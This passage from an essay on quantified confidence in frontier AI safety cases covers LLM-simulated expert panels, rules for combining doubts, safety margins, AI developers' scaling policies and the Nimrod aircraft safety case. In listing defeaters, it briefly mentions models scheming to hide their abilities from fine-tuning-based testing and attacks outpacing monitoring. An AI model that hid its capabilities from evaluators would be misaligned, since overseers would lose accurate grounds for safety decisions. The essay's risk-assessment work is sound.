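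Barrett and colleagues also propose a score for ranking defeaters, which adds the probability that a defeater is true to the gain from refuting it, then divides by the effort of investigating it. I would not use it in that form. For the defeater about unnoticed attacks, the probability is 0.75 and the gain is 0.08, so the gain barely affects the ranking. They acknowledge the imbalance and recommend testing how much the choice of weights changes the result.

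### A panel of language models

Someone still has to supply the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues had no human experts available, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in 40 expert roles, such as economist and policy analyst. Each copy gave a probability, received a summary of the others' answers and answered again. This continued for up to five rounds, stopping early if the answers were close together.

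The panel estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was true. Seven estimates fell between 62% and 73%, including 71% for the worry that cyber risks may outpace monitoring and 67% for the worry that developers have reasons not to shut a model down. The eighth was 19%, for the possibility that models scheme to hide their abilities from testers who use fine-tuning (further training) to bring them out. If the eight were independent and any one would defeat the case, the chance that none was true would be about 0.03%. That figure applies to the unfinished template, because Barrett and colleagues expected a developer to remove or reduce most of these defeaters before relying on the case.

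To check the method, the panel was given 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was reportedly better calibrated than the human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities matched more closely how often the events happened, even though the humans could use news from months after the model's data ended.

This is weak support for the estimates of defeaters. If half of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, so good calibration does not require much insight. The panel's answers were less extreme than the humans'. The Metaculus questions also had definite outcomes, whereas the defeater "serious attacks may stay undisclosed" is almost certainly true of some attacks, and its importance depends on how many. A panel cannot give a meaningful probability until someone specifies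 how many undisclosed attacks would count.

Barrett and colleagues ran the panel ten times and found that its average answers varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. That makes the method reproducible, but its simulated experts may all share a mistake, like SaferAI's. The method also gives more weight to experts whose answers change least between rounds, which rewards stubbornness as much as knowledge. The one low estimate concerned deception by language models, and a language model is a questionable sole source for that estimate.

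The model's training data also ended in October 2023, so by late 2026 it lacked three years of evidence about cyberattacks and how AI models behave. Newer models might estimate these probabilities better, but someone would have to test them on questions that resemble defeaters. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to rely on human experts for now, perhaps with help from models.

### Separate lines of argument

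A developer can avoid the steady loss of confidence by adding a separate argument for the same claim. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an engineer who wants to show that a program contains no unreachable code (code that should never run). Testing makes her 95% confident, and an automated analysis of the code makes her 90% confident. If the two methods miss problems independently, she can multiply her doubts instead of applying the product rule to her confidences. The chance that both methods have missed a problem is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so she can be 99.5% confident.

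She also needs a side-claim that the two methods are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose she is 90% confident of that, multiply 99.5% by 90%, and get just under 90%. But this is lower than the 95% she had from testing alone, which makes no sense if the only doubt is about independence. If the analysis merely repeats what the tests found, she still has 95% confidence from the tests, so her overall confidence should be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. Multiplying by 90% is right only for a doubt that would invalidate both lines of argument.

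Such doubts are common. In another invented example, a developer has two arguments that its safeguard works, each of which would justify 90% confidence by itself. Both assume that real attackers are no more skilled than the testers, and neither supports the claim if that is false. The arguments are otherwise independent.

| Confidence in the shared assumption | Confidence from both arguments together |
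| --- | --- |
| 100% | 99% |
| 99% | 98.2% |
| 95% | 94.7% |
| 90% | 90% |

At 95% confidence, more arguments of the same kind could not raise the total above 95%. The developer would gain more by finding out how skilled real attackers are.

A starting belief can also be a shared assumption. If the engineer was 90% confident before either check and is still 90% confident after the code analysis, she learned nothing from it. Bayes' rule then gives 95% for the two checks together, the same as for testing alone. Multiplying the doubts would count her initial belief twice and give 99.5%. This is a practical reason to assess how much evidence each check adds before combining them.

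### Choosing a rule to fit the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product and sum-of-doubts rules for general use. They found that both give very low figures for the top claim and largely ignore the shape of the argument. They now choose a rule according to how the parts support the conclusion. In one of their examples, an assessor has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence in three claims:

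| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All must be true, and any dependence is possible | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Product | 61% |
| All must be true, and each builds on the ones before | Product, with 89% and 95% for the second and third claims once the earlier ones hold | 76% |
| Each covers a separate third of the possible situations | Average | 85% |
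| The claims cover the same ground | Highest value | 90% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion independently | Product of doubts | 99.7% |

The same three claims can justify an overall confidence anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, depending on the rule used to combine them, so a reviewer should examine that rule before arguing about the inputs. A developer under pressure to release a model will be tempted to describe its claims as independent lines of support when the conclusion needs all of them.

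Averaging is especially risky for a case about catastrophes. It is correct if exactly one of several situations will arise and the developer wants the chance that the system copes with it. But suppose the developer claims to have dealt with all ten hazards on a list and is 90% confident about each. The average is 90%, but if the hazards are independent, the chance that it has dealt with all ten is only about 35%. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a weighted average for arguments divided by hazard, so a reviewer needs to check which of these two claims the developer is making.

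They also reworked Barrett and colleagues' example. Revising the case depends on detecting the attack, and taking the model offline depends on both, so they multiplied the conditional probabilities and got 21.8%. They note that the product is exact because the original estimates already assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded. However, they left out the side-claim that the steps follow without delay. Including its 80% brings the answer back to 17%. The example is therefore weak even under a better theory of the argument.

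### Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory

When claims depend on one another in more complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network. This is a diagram whose nodes are uncertain facts and whose arrows show which facts influence which. For each node, the assessor supplies a probability for every combination of the facts that point to it. When one fact becomes known, software uses Bayes' rule to update all the probabilities.

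In their example, engineers test a program by comparing its outputs with the expected outputs from an "oracle". The program and the oracle are both derived from the same specification, so one error in it can make both wrong. The network represents this link, which neither the product rule nor the average can. An assessor can also use the network to see what would happen if a fact changed. Using input probabilities they admit they made up, Bloomfield and Rushby report that a faulty program passes the tests 33% of the time, and 13% of the time if engineers first make sure that the specification is easy to test.

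Those inputs, as printed, actually give about 14% and 8%. That is still an improvement, but few readers would notice the discrepancy without rebuilding the network, whereas anyone can check a sum of doubts by hand. Networks also need more inputs. A claim that depends on seven yes-or-no facts can require up to 128 probabilities, one for each combination, while the simpler rules require seven.

An ordinary probability of 50% can mean strong evidence on both sides or no evidence at all. Dempster–Shafer theory separates these cases by allowing an assessor to leave some belief uncommitted. For example, an assessor can put 70% of their belief on "true" and 10% on "false", and leave 20% uncommitted. The belief in the claim is then 70%, and its plausibility, which is all the belief not committed against it, is 90%.

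The standard rule for combining two sources multiplies their assignments, discards the part where they contradict each other and rescales the rest. If two independent sources both give the figures above, they contradict each other on 14% of the total, and rescaling gives a belief of about 90% and a plausibility of about 94%. Discarding the contradictions is questionable in a safety case, where disagreement between sources is something to investigate. Researchers have proposed many alternative rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that the theory's details remain unsettled.

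| | Sum of doubts | Bayesian network | Dempster–Shafer theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependence between claims | Allows for any, represents none | Represents it explicitly | Standard rule assumes independent sources |
| Several arguments for one claim | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lack of evidence kept apart from disbelief | No | No | Yes |
| What the assessor supplies | One figure per component | A probability for each combination | Belief for each set of possibilities, and a choice of rule |

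Bloomfield and Rushby think Dempster–Shafer theory adds nothing to their method, because they deal with the evidence against the claim before they calculate anything. Barrett and colleagues are more open to both alternatives, as long as someone checks the logic separately first. For a frontier AI case, I would use the sum of doubts for most of the argument and a small Bayesian network where one fact clearly affects several claims. Uncommitted belief is attractive in a field with so little data, but a range of probabilities expresses much the same thing and is easier to explain.

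### Counterexamples and replies

The best-known criticism of all such calculations is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), in which the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined 12 techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or something related, and one used weighted averages. Most of the inventors had supported their technique only with an example in which it gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway made small changes to these examples and got implausible answers from nine of the techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example to reproduce and one had an example that was not suited to such changes.

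One of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples has 21 hazards, 20 of which engineers have ruled out by mathematical proof. The Dempster–Shafer technique rates the support for the overall safety claim at 80%. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the good evidence on one hazard with evidence that was 90% against the claim, the rating fell only to 77%, because the evidence on the other hazards outweighed it. They then merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, and the rating fell to 8%, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed.

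In one example, an engineer's confidence that a list of hazards is complete drops from 99.9% to 0.1%, but a technique based on Bayesian networks lowers confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%. On one questionnaire, a list of hazards written by one incompetent engineer and checked by another would score very high, as long as the two worked independently and someone had recorded their training.

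Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would avoid these mistakes because it checks the logic before calculating a figure. A case that treated a hazard as dealt with when 90% of the evidence is against this would fail that check. They would also reject a case whose hazard list is almost certainly incomplete. For less extreme values, they multiply confidence in the list by confidence in the rest of the argument, which gives much more sensible totals. With 90% confidence in the rest of the argument, the total is 76.5% if confidence in the list is 85%, and 89.9% if it is 99.9%.

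This reply works for extreme cases, but it depends on the threshold assessors choose. A hazard they are 5% sure about will fail the first stage, but one at 70% might pass, and averaging over 20 hazards would then hide it. Barrett and colleagues found that the method sets no threshold for the weight of evidence required. A developer should therefore set a minimum for each component in advance and report the weakest component alongside the total.

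Graydon and Holloway have the stronger argument about splitting and merging hazards. Two hazards, one at 95% confidence and one at 50%, average 72.5%. If an analyst splits the first into ten parts, each still at 95%, the average rises to 91%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived and say that confidence in each part would be lower than in the whole. That may be true when a test campaign is cut into ten pieces, but it isn't always true when a hazard is split. Their weighted average is a better answer. If each hazard is weighted by its share of the risk, the ten parts together have the same weight as the original hazard, and the average stays at 72.5%. But the developer then has to estimate the risk from each hazard, and those estimates are uncertain.

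None of these replies answers Graydon and Holloway's main complaint, that hardly anyone has tested whether such figures are trustworthy. They found one experiment, in which 31 master's students assessed short arguments on a five-point scale. When the students judged the same argument twice, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point, and the answers from the technique being tested differed from theirs by about as much. The experimenters had also used the students' answers to set up the technique, which makes its performance hard to judge. The only other evidence was a survey of 21 safety experts. After seeing a presentation about a technique, 13 of them agreed that it would make assessments more accurate.

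Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests. Different assessors should get similar figures for the same argument, different acceptable arguments for the same system should get similar figures, and systems with higher figures should have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby support their new rules with derivations and worked examples, neither of which is one of these tests. AI researchers could start on the first two now by giving several teams the same safety case to assess. The third would need a record of accidents, which frontier AI does not have, and for catastrophes the goal is never to have one.

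### Using the figures

Practitioners are mostly sceptical of quantified confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 viewed it negatively and only one positively. Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, say such methods have been adopted slowly partly because their inputs are subjective, their results are hard to interpret and they are difficult to apply to large cases. Their alternative lets assessors describe their confidence in ordinary words, which the software represents as overlapping ranges of numbers. This suits most judgements, which are vague, but a developer that has promised to keep a risk below 0.1% a year will eventually need to state its confidence more precisely than "high".

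Confidence expressed in words can also be misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, American decision-makers interpreted an assessment that the plan had a "fair chance" differently. They contrast this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low, although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

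They themselves advise treating an absolute figure with caution. According to Barrett and colleagues, they attach little significance to the figure for a top-level claim by itself, and would use it mainly to compare versions of an argument or decide where more work would help. They also think these calculations best suit less critical systems. In slides for NCC Group (2024), Bloomfield described the purpose as exploring assessments and trade-offs, "not deliver verdict", and Barrett and colleagues agreed after their own trial.

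This advice is awkward for a quantified safety case, because whoever approves the model needs to know how likely the argument is to be wrong, and they can't learn that by comparing two arguments. I would still ask the developer for an absolute confidence figure, calculated from the sum of all the doubts, with each one listed in order of size. Adding up doubts doesn't require assuming they are independent, so the stated confidence can be too high only if the developer has underestimated a doubt or left one out. A reviewer can challenge each doubt on the list and see immediately how much the total changes.

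## How large the safety margin must be

The developer in the invented example calculated that it could be about 80% confident that its safeguard fails on less than 5% of attempts. That is too little confidence for a claim that only just meets the target, so the developer must support a stricter claim, gain more confidence, or both. How far it must go depends on what could go wrong.

### Margins in engineering

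Structural engineers divide the load a part can carry by the largest load they expect it to carry, and call the result the factor of safety. For large passenger aircraft it is normally 1.5. The rule is easy to check, but parts with the same factor can have very different risks of failure. Suppose a beam can carry 150 tonnes on average and the load averages 100. If the gap between strength and load follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 tonnes, the load exceeds the strength about once in 3.5 million cases. With a standard deviation of 30 tonnes, it does so about once in 21 cases.

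Nuclear engineers account for uncertainty with a "95/95" criterion, which requires them to be 95% confident that at least 95% of the possible outcomes of an accident stay within a limit, such as a maximum temperature for the metal around the fuel. One common method is to simulate the accident 59 times with inputs picked at random from their plausible ranges. The highest result is, with 95% confidence, an upper bound on the 95th percentile, by the same arithmetic as for 59 trials of a safeguard without a failure. Running more simulations does not correct errors in the computer model itself.

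American weapons laboratories, which stopped exploding nuclear devices in 1992, define the margin as the gap between expected and minimum acceptable performance. They divide this margin by its uncertainty and want a ratio comfortably above one.

This ratio can show a problem that a factor of safety does not. Suppose the safeguard in the invented example fails on 2% of attempts. With an unmitigated risk of 2% a year, the residual risk is 2% × 2%, or 0.04% a year. The tolerance is 0.1%, so the factor of safety is 2.5. But at the 95th percentile, the unmitigated risk is 6% and the residual risk is 0.12%, which is above the tolerance. The margin is 0.06 percentage points and the uncertainty is 0.08, so the ratio is only 0.75.

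An AI developer needs a safety margin for errors in its risk estimate, for changes after the assessment, and for mistakes in the safety case's argument. It should set a separate margin for each because these problems have different remedies. More data reduces estimation error, and more frequent assessments leave less time for change, but neither corrects a false assumption that everyone shares.

### Turning doubt into a failure probability

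Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out how much a doubt about a reliability claim should add to the expected rate of failure. Suppose an assessor is 1 − *x* confident that a safeguard's failure probability is at most *y*, and will say nothing more precise. Many distributions of belief fit that statement. In the worst one, the failure probability is exactly *y* if the claim is true, and the safeguard always fails if the claim is false. The chance that the safeguard fails on a randomly chosen attempt is therefore at most:

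*x + (1 − x)y*

In the invented example, 95% confidence in a failure probability of at most 2% gives 5% + 95% × 2%, or 6.9%. This misses the 5% target, even though the claimed 2% is well below it. To meet the target with the 2% claim, the developer would need about 97% confidence. At 95% confidence, the 5% doubt already equals the target, so the developer would have to claim that the safeguard never fails.

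The result depends heavily on how badly the safeguard performs if the claim is false. If it would still stop 70% of attempts, the expected failure probability is 5% × 30% + 95% × 2%, or 3.4%, and the developer meets the target. This table gives the confidence needed to reach 5%, rounded up to a whole percentage:

| Claimed failure probability | Confidence needed if a wrong claim means total failure | Confidence needed if it means 30% failure |
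| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 96% | 87% |
| 2% | 97% | 90% |
| 3% | 98% | 93% |
| 4% | 99% | 97% |

Bloomfield and colleagues mention this variation, in which the assessor is sure of not being wrong by more than some factor, but warn that it is harder to defend. Test results support it less than they seem to. A safeguard that failed on 30% of the test attacks would have less than a one in a billion chance of passing 59 trials without a failure, so passing them all does rule out large failure rates against attacks like those in the test. The main remaining risk is that real attackers use methods the testers never tried, against which the safeguard may well fail completely. To defend a 30% limit on the failure rate, the developer needs something that works even against untested methods, such as a separate team that notices misuse and closes accounts.

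The confidence in the formula must also account for every doubt about the claim, not just chance variation in test results. The developer with 80% confidence in a 5% failure probability has an expected failure probability of up to 24%, and so a residual risk of up to 0.48% a year. Even with the 30% assumption, the expected failure probability is up to 10% and the residual risk up to 0.2% a year, twice the tolerance.

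Engineers who need a failure probability below one in 1,000 sometimes argue for one in 10,000, treating the extra factor of ten as a safety margin. Bloomfield and colleagues show that this works only if the engineers are at least 99.91% confident in the stricter figure. For a target of one in 100,000, the same margin would require more than 99.999% confidence. The researchers doubt that experts would claim that much confidence, or be believed if they did.

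The formula is deliberately pessimistic. In an experiment in the same paper, twelve experts judged the failure rate of a safety function. Three distrusted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it failed on no more than 1% of demands, the upper limit for safety integrity level 2. From that figure alone, the formula gives a failure probability of up to 10.9%. But the nine had also said how likely they thought higher failure rates were, and the average of their full distributions was about 1%. A developer that can defend a full distribution therefore needs a much smaller margin than one that can defend only a single confidence figure.

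Even without the worst-case assumption, wider uncertainty raises the average failure probability. Bloomfield and colleagues modelled an assessor who thinks the most likely value is 0.3%, well inside level 2. With a fairly narrow lognormal distribution, the average is 0.4%. Once confidence that the system belongs in level 2 or better drops to about 67%, the average passes 1%, which puts the system in level 1. This helps explain why assessors often claim one level less than the evidence seems to support. Assessors of the protection software for the Sizewell B power station weakened its reliability claim tenfold because they doubted how well it had been developed.

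Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a discount of two levels, or a factor of about 100, for arguments that depend mainly on expert judgement and on having followed the right procedures. An AI developer that applied this discount to the 5% target would need evidence pointing to a failure probability of 0.05%, which few could produce. The alternative is to spend money on raising confidence in the argument. Two of the three researchers had helped to propose that operators should be "as confident as reasonably practicable", as a companion to the ALARP rule. This principle would require a developer to run an inexpensive, informative test even if the test did not change the safeguard.

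### When the argument is more likely to fail than the system

The same reasoning applies to the probability of a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that scientists who calculate a one in a billion chance of disaster have really calculated the chance given that their argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then:

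*P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)*

Suppose the calculated risk of disaster is one in a billion, but the argument behind that figure has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is one in 1,000, the total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Bloomfield and colleagues' formula is the special case in which failure is certain if the claim is wrong.

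A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which estimates that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many other papers have flaws that don't require retraction. Even hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

The main examples come from physics, where people worried that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One influential analysis put the risk that "strange matter" from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York would do so below two in a billion a year. The argument had around 30 steps. If each had just a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk. The argument turned out to have a flaw, which nobody noticed until the collider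 had been running for five years. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the flaw and arrived at an even lower risk, below one in a trillion a year, but the people who approved the collider were lucky that the conclusion held.

Physicists assessing the safety of the Large Hadron Collider offered several arguments in sequence. They expected any microscopic black holes it produced to evaporate. If that was wrong, the holes should keep their electric charge, and charged holes made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If that was wrong too, holes that could grow fast enough to threaten the Earth would have swallowed dense stars long ago. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers part of the doubt left by the one before.

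They still thought the assessment was incomplete. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the whole argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for such a low figure. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the black-hole analysis, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Nobody can be that sure of an argument, so the figure is a poor guide to how worried people should be.

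Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, but when an estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They also address the objection that their argument would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this is harmless. They reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. This reply does not help an AI developer, because there are plausible ways for a model to cause harm.

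A possible flaw in the safety argument seems to matter less when the tolerance is 0.1% a year than when it is one in a billion. In the invented example, if a flawed argument means that the safeguard does nothing, the risk is 2% a year. A 1% chance of a flaw therefore adds 0.02%, a fifth of the tolerance. If the tolerance were 0.001%, the added risk would be 20 times the tolerance. A developer that adopts a stricter tolerance has to improve its argument as well as its safeguard, and running more trials will not improve the argument.

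The 2% might also be wrong, and using cautious inputs would not necessarily reveal the error. In 1954 American weapons designers predicted that the Castle Bravo test would yield between four and eight megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. A margin based on the range of predictions would have been too small. Ord and colleagues therefore ask for estimates that hold up even if the theory, model or calculation is wrong, not just pessimistic values within one model.

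### Planning for a higher threat

The developer can also allow for error in its estimate of the threat by planning for the 95th percentile of unmitigated risk, 6% a year, instead of the average of 2%. The permitted failure probability falls from 5% to 0.1% ÷ 6%, or about 1.7%. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer needs 179 clean trials instead of 59.

If the developer treats its test result as a degree of belief, two 95% limits guarantee only 90% confidence that both hold, because each leaves a 5% doubt and, by the sum-of-doubts rule, the total doubt could be as high as 10%. To guarantee 95% confidence, the developer could use two 97.5% limits. With the lognormal distribution from the earlier example, it would then plan for an unmitigated risk of about 8%, permit a failure probability of about 1.2%, and need just under 300 clean trials.

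Combining pessimistic estimates of the threat and the safeguard will usually be much too cautious. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the threat will often be milder than expected when the safeguard is slightly worse. Suppose the two quantities are independent, equally uncertain and lognormally distributed. Multiplying their 95th percentiles then gives the 99th percentile of the residual risk. With four such quantities, the true risk would exceed the product of their 95th percentiles only about once in 2,000 cases.

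Too large a margin can make an adequate safeguard fail its tests. A safeguard that fails on 1% of attempts is good enough even for the strictest of the targets above, but it would have only a 17% chance of getting through 179 trials without a failure, and about a 5% chance of getting through 300. The developer would probably reject it, or keep tightening it until it also blocked many legitimate users. Hidden margins also cause problems. If the threat analysts, testers and managers each add some caution without telling the others, nobody knows how large the total margin is, and someone who wants to release the model can argue that there must be plenty to spare.

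A better method is to keep the full distributions until the end, include any links between them, and apply one explicit margin to the total. The developer also has to say whether its tolerance applies to the average or to a high percentile, because a developer that uses the average for one release and the 95th percentile for the next can make almost any model pass. The average of 2% includes the chance that the true figure is 6% or more, so someone who cares only about the overall probability of catastrophe can use it, as long as the distribution is right. Planning for 6% protects against a distribution that is too low, which is a danger because experts can be overconfident.

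### A margin for change

Even a correct estimate goes out of date. Suppose the safeguard in the invented example fails on 2% of attempts, so that the residual risk starts 2.5 times below the tolerance, and that the unmitigated risk doubles every six months as models improve and attackers learn to use them. The margin lasts about eight months. The developer can also run the calculation backwards to find how large the margin should be:

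*margin for change = 2^((time between assessments + time to respond) ÷ doubling time)*

If the developer assesses the risk every six months and needs two months to strengthen the safeguard, the margin has to be a factor of about 2.5. If it could assess the risk only once a year, the factor would have to be about five. The doubling time behind these figures is a guess, but reviewers can compare it with what happens and correct it.

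Adding this margin to the one for mistakes in the argument makes the requirement very demanding, because the expected failure probability now has to start at 2% instead of 5%. If a wrong claim means total failure, a developer that claims a 1% failure probability must be 99% confident in that claim. But in the earlier example, doubts about how closely test attacks resemble real ones alone came to 10%.

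Restricting access may be easier than reaching that much confidence. If only vetted customers could use the model's most dangerous abilities and serious attempts fell from ten a year to two, the unmitigated risk would be 0.4% a year. With the same factor of 2.5 for change, the expected failure probability could be as high as 10%, and the developer would need only about 91% confidence in its 1% claim. The developer would also have to show that the vetting works.

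### Margin rules for AI

AI developers have mostly built safety margins into the timing of their tests rather than into estimates of risk. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, for example, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in data and algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning. It planned to design its early-warning tests so that a model would trigger them before it came within one of these intervals of a "critical capability level", the company's term for a capability threshold.

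This rule sized the buffer to cover what can change between two tests. But a buffer exactly as long as the gap between tests leaves no time to respond, because a model that narrowly missed triggering the warning at one test could reach the threshold by the next. Google DeepMind dealt with this by promising to pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise tests, if its safeguards were not ready. The rule also did not translate compute into risk. If a sixfold increase in compute raised each attacker's chance of success from 0.2% to 1%, the unmitigated risk in the invented example would rise from 2% to about 10% a year.

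Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still gives the reason for a safety margin but does not specify its size. The company sets "alert thresholds" only "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next full assessment. It assesses each new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if their abilities have increased enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. If progress makes the "safety buffer" inadequate, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold.

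Google DeepMind may also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level is still distant. This is reasonable when a test has turned out to be too easy, but unless the company states the size of the buffer, outsiders cannot tell whether it has corrected the threshold or reduced the margin. Version 3.1 of its framework also introduced "tracked capability levels", which mark abilities that could cause significant but less than severe harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes these levels from alert thresholds. Because they concern a different harm, they do not provide a margin below the critical level.

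Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the company relaxed this in 2024 to a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements after training. If risk doubles every six months, lengthening the interval from three months to six raises the margin needed between tests from a factor of 1.4 to 2. The post also complains that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due.

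A safety margin can keep a conclusion correct even when tests underestimate a model. In a reply to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee wrote that the company's tests had significantly underestimated what its models could do, but that the models were far enough below the thresholds that better testing would probably not have put them over. As models improve, that margin shrinks and underestimating them matters more.

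Anthropic replaced the scheme in February 2026 and now publishes Risk Reports, which assess its models' abilities, the threats and the safeguards together. The reports appear every three to six months, according to AI News' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot specify in detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make "a strong argument", for example that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This lets a developer consider the whole argument, which a compute interval did not allow. But the recommendation puts no number on "strong" or "significantly", so developers cannot use it to determine how large a margin to keep.

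*Responsible Scaling*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tentatively suggested setting the threshold for one of Anthropic's safety levels, ASL-3, at a hundredth of the risk for the next level, ASL-4. If ASL-4 began at a risk of one in 10,000 a year before safeguards, ASL-3 would begin at one in a million. A model whose risk doubled every six months would take more than three years to get from the ASL-3 threshold to the ASL-4 threshold.

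The European Commission's code has the broadest margin rule. Measure 4.1 requires a margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allows for limitations, changes and uncertainties in the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. For example, a model might improve after it is assessed. For the assessment itself, the code mentions tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability and the past accuracy of similar assessments. People might also circumvent, deactivate or subvert the safeguards. The rule covers estimation error and change well. Only the item on past accuracy comes close to addressing a mistake in the safety argument, and frontier AI has little history of such assessments.

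The code doesn't specify how large safety margins must be or how to calculate them. It does require a company to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with details of the margins it used and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The AI Office could therefore ask how large the margin is, how much growth in risk it allows for, and when that growth would use it up.

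## Independent challenge and keeping the case up to date

A developer that sets its own safety margin also chooses most of the figures behind it, and usually wants to release the model. Even honest staff can overrate the safety case, because people arguing that a system is safe look for evidence of safety and tend to stop once they have enough. Reviewers are supposed to correct this, but they can fail badly, as they did before the loss of a British military aircraft in 2006.

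### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The danger had existed for decades. The manufacturers fitted the duct in about 1969, added to it in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

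The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for its aircraft in 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case and a ministry team did the third, with QinetiQ, another defence company, as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, which quotes the review.

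The result was a large pile of paper meant to show that the aircraft was safe, but BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". These included H73, a fire started by the duct. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE did not tell the ministry how much work it had left undone. The ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read BAE's reports carefully. The team later rated H73 as "tolerable". QinetiQ approved BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

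Three organisations had a chance to catch the mistake, but their reviews had a common cause of failure: all three were affected by the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That belief was poorly founded, because by Littlewood and Strigini's rule, an observer who knows only that there have been 30 years without a failure should expect only even odds of another 30 without one. The refuelling equipment had also been in place for only about half of those 30 years, and the RAF had been using the aircraft more heavily since the late 1990s.

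People who might have objected to the safety case never saw it. According to extracts from the review in an Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) guide for inspectors, operators at the Nimrods' base did not know the original safety case existed, and the full version was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE site. Haddon-Cave also thought a ruptured duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

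BAE replied that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported. Most of the wreckage disappeared, so nobody can be certain where the fuel came from. But the criticism of the safety case doesn't depend on the fuel's source, because Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel.

Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them short, easy to understand and written in-house. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to a December 2009 statement, and set up an independent airworthiness authority. However, Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

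### Leveson's criticism and the evidence

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem lies in the method itself. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among her objections, because authors look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached. She also objects that they often write the case after the design is finished. In a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised her further worry that a regulator who reads such an argument may adopt its authors' way of thinking instead of opposing them.

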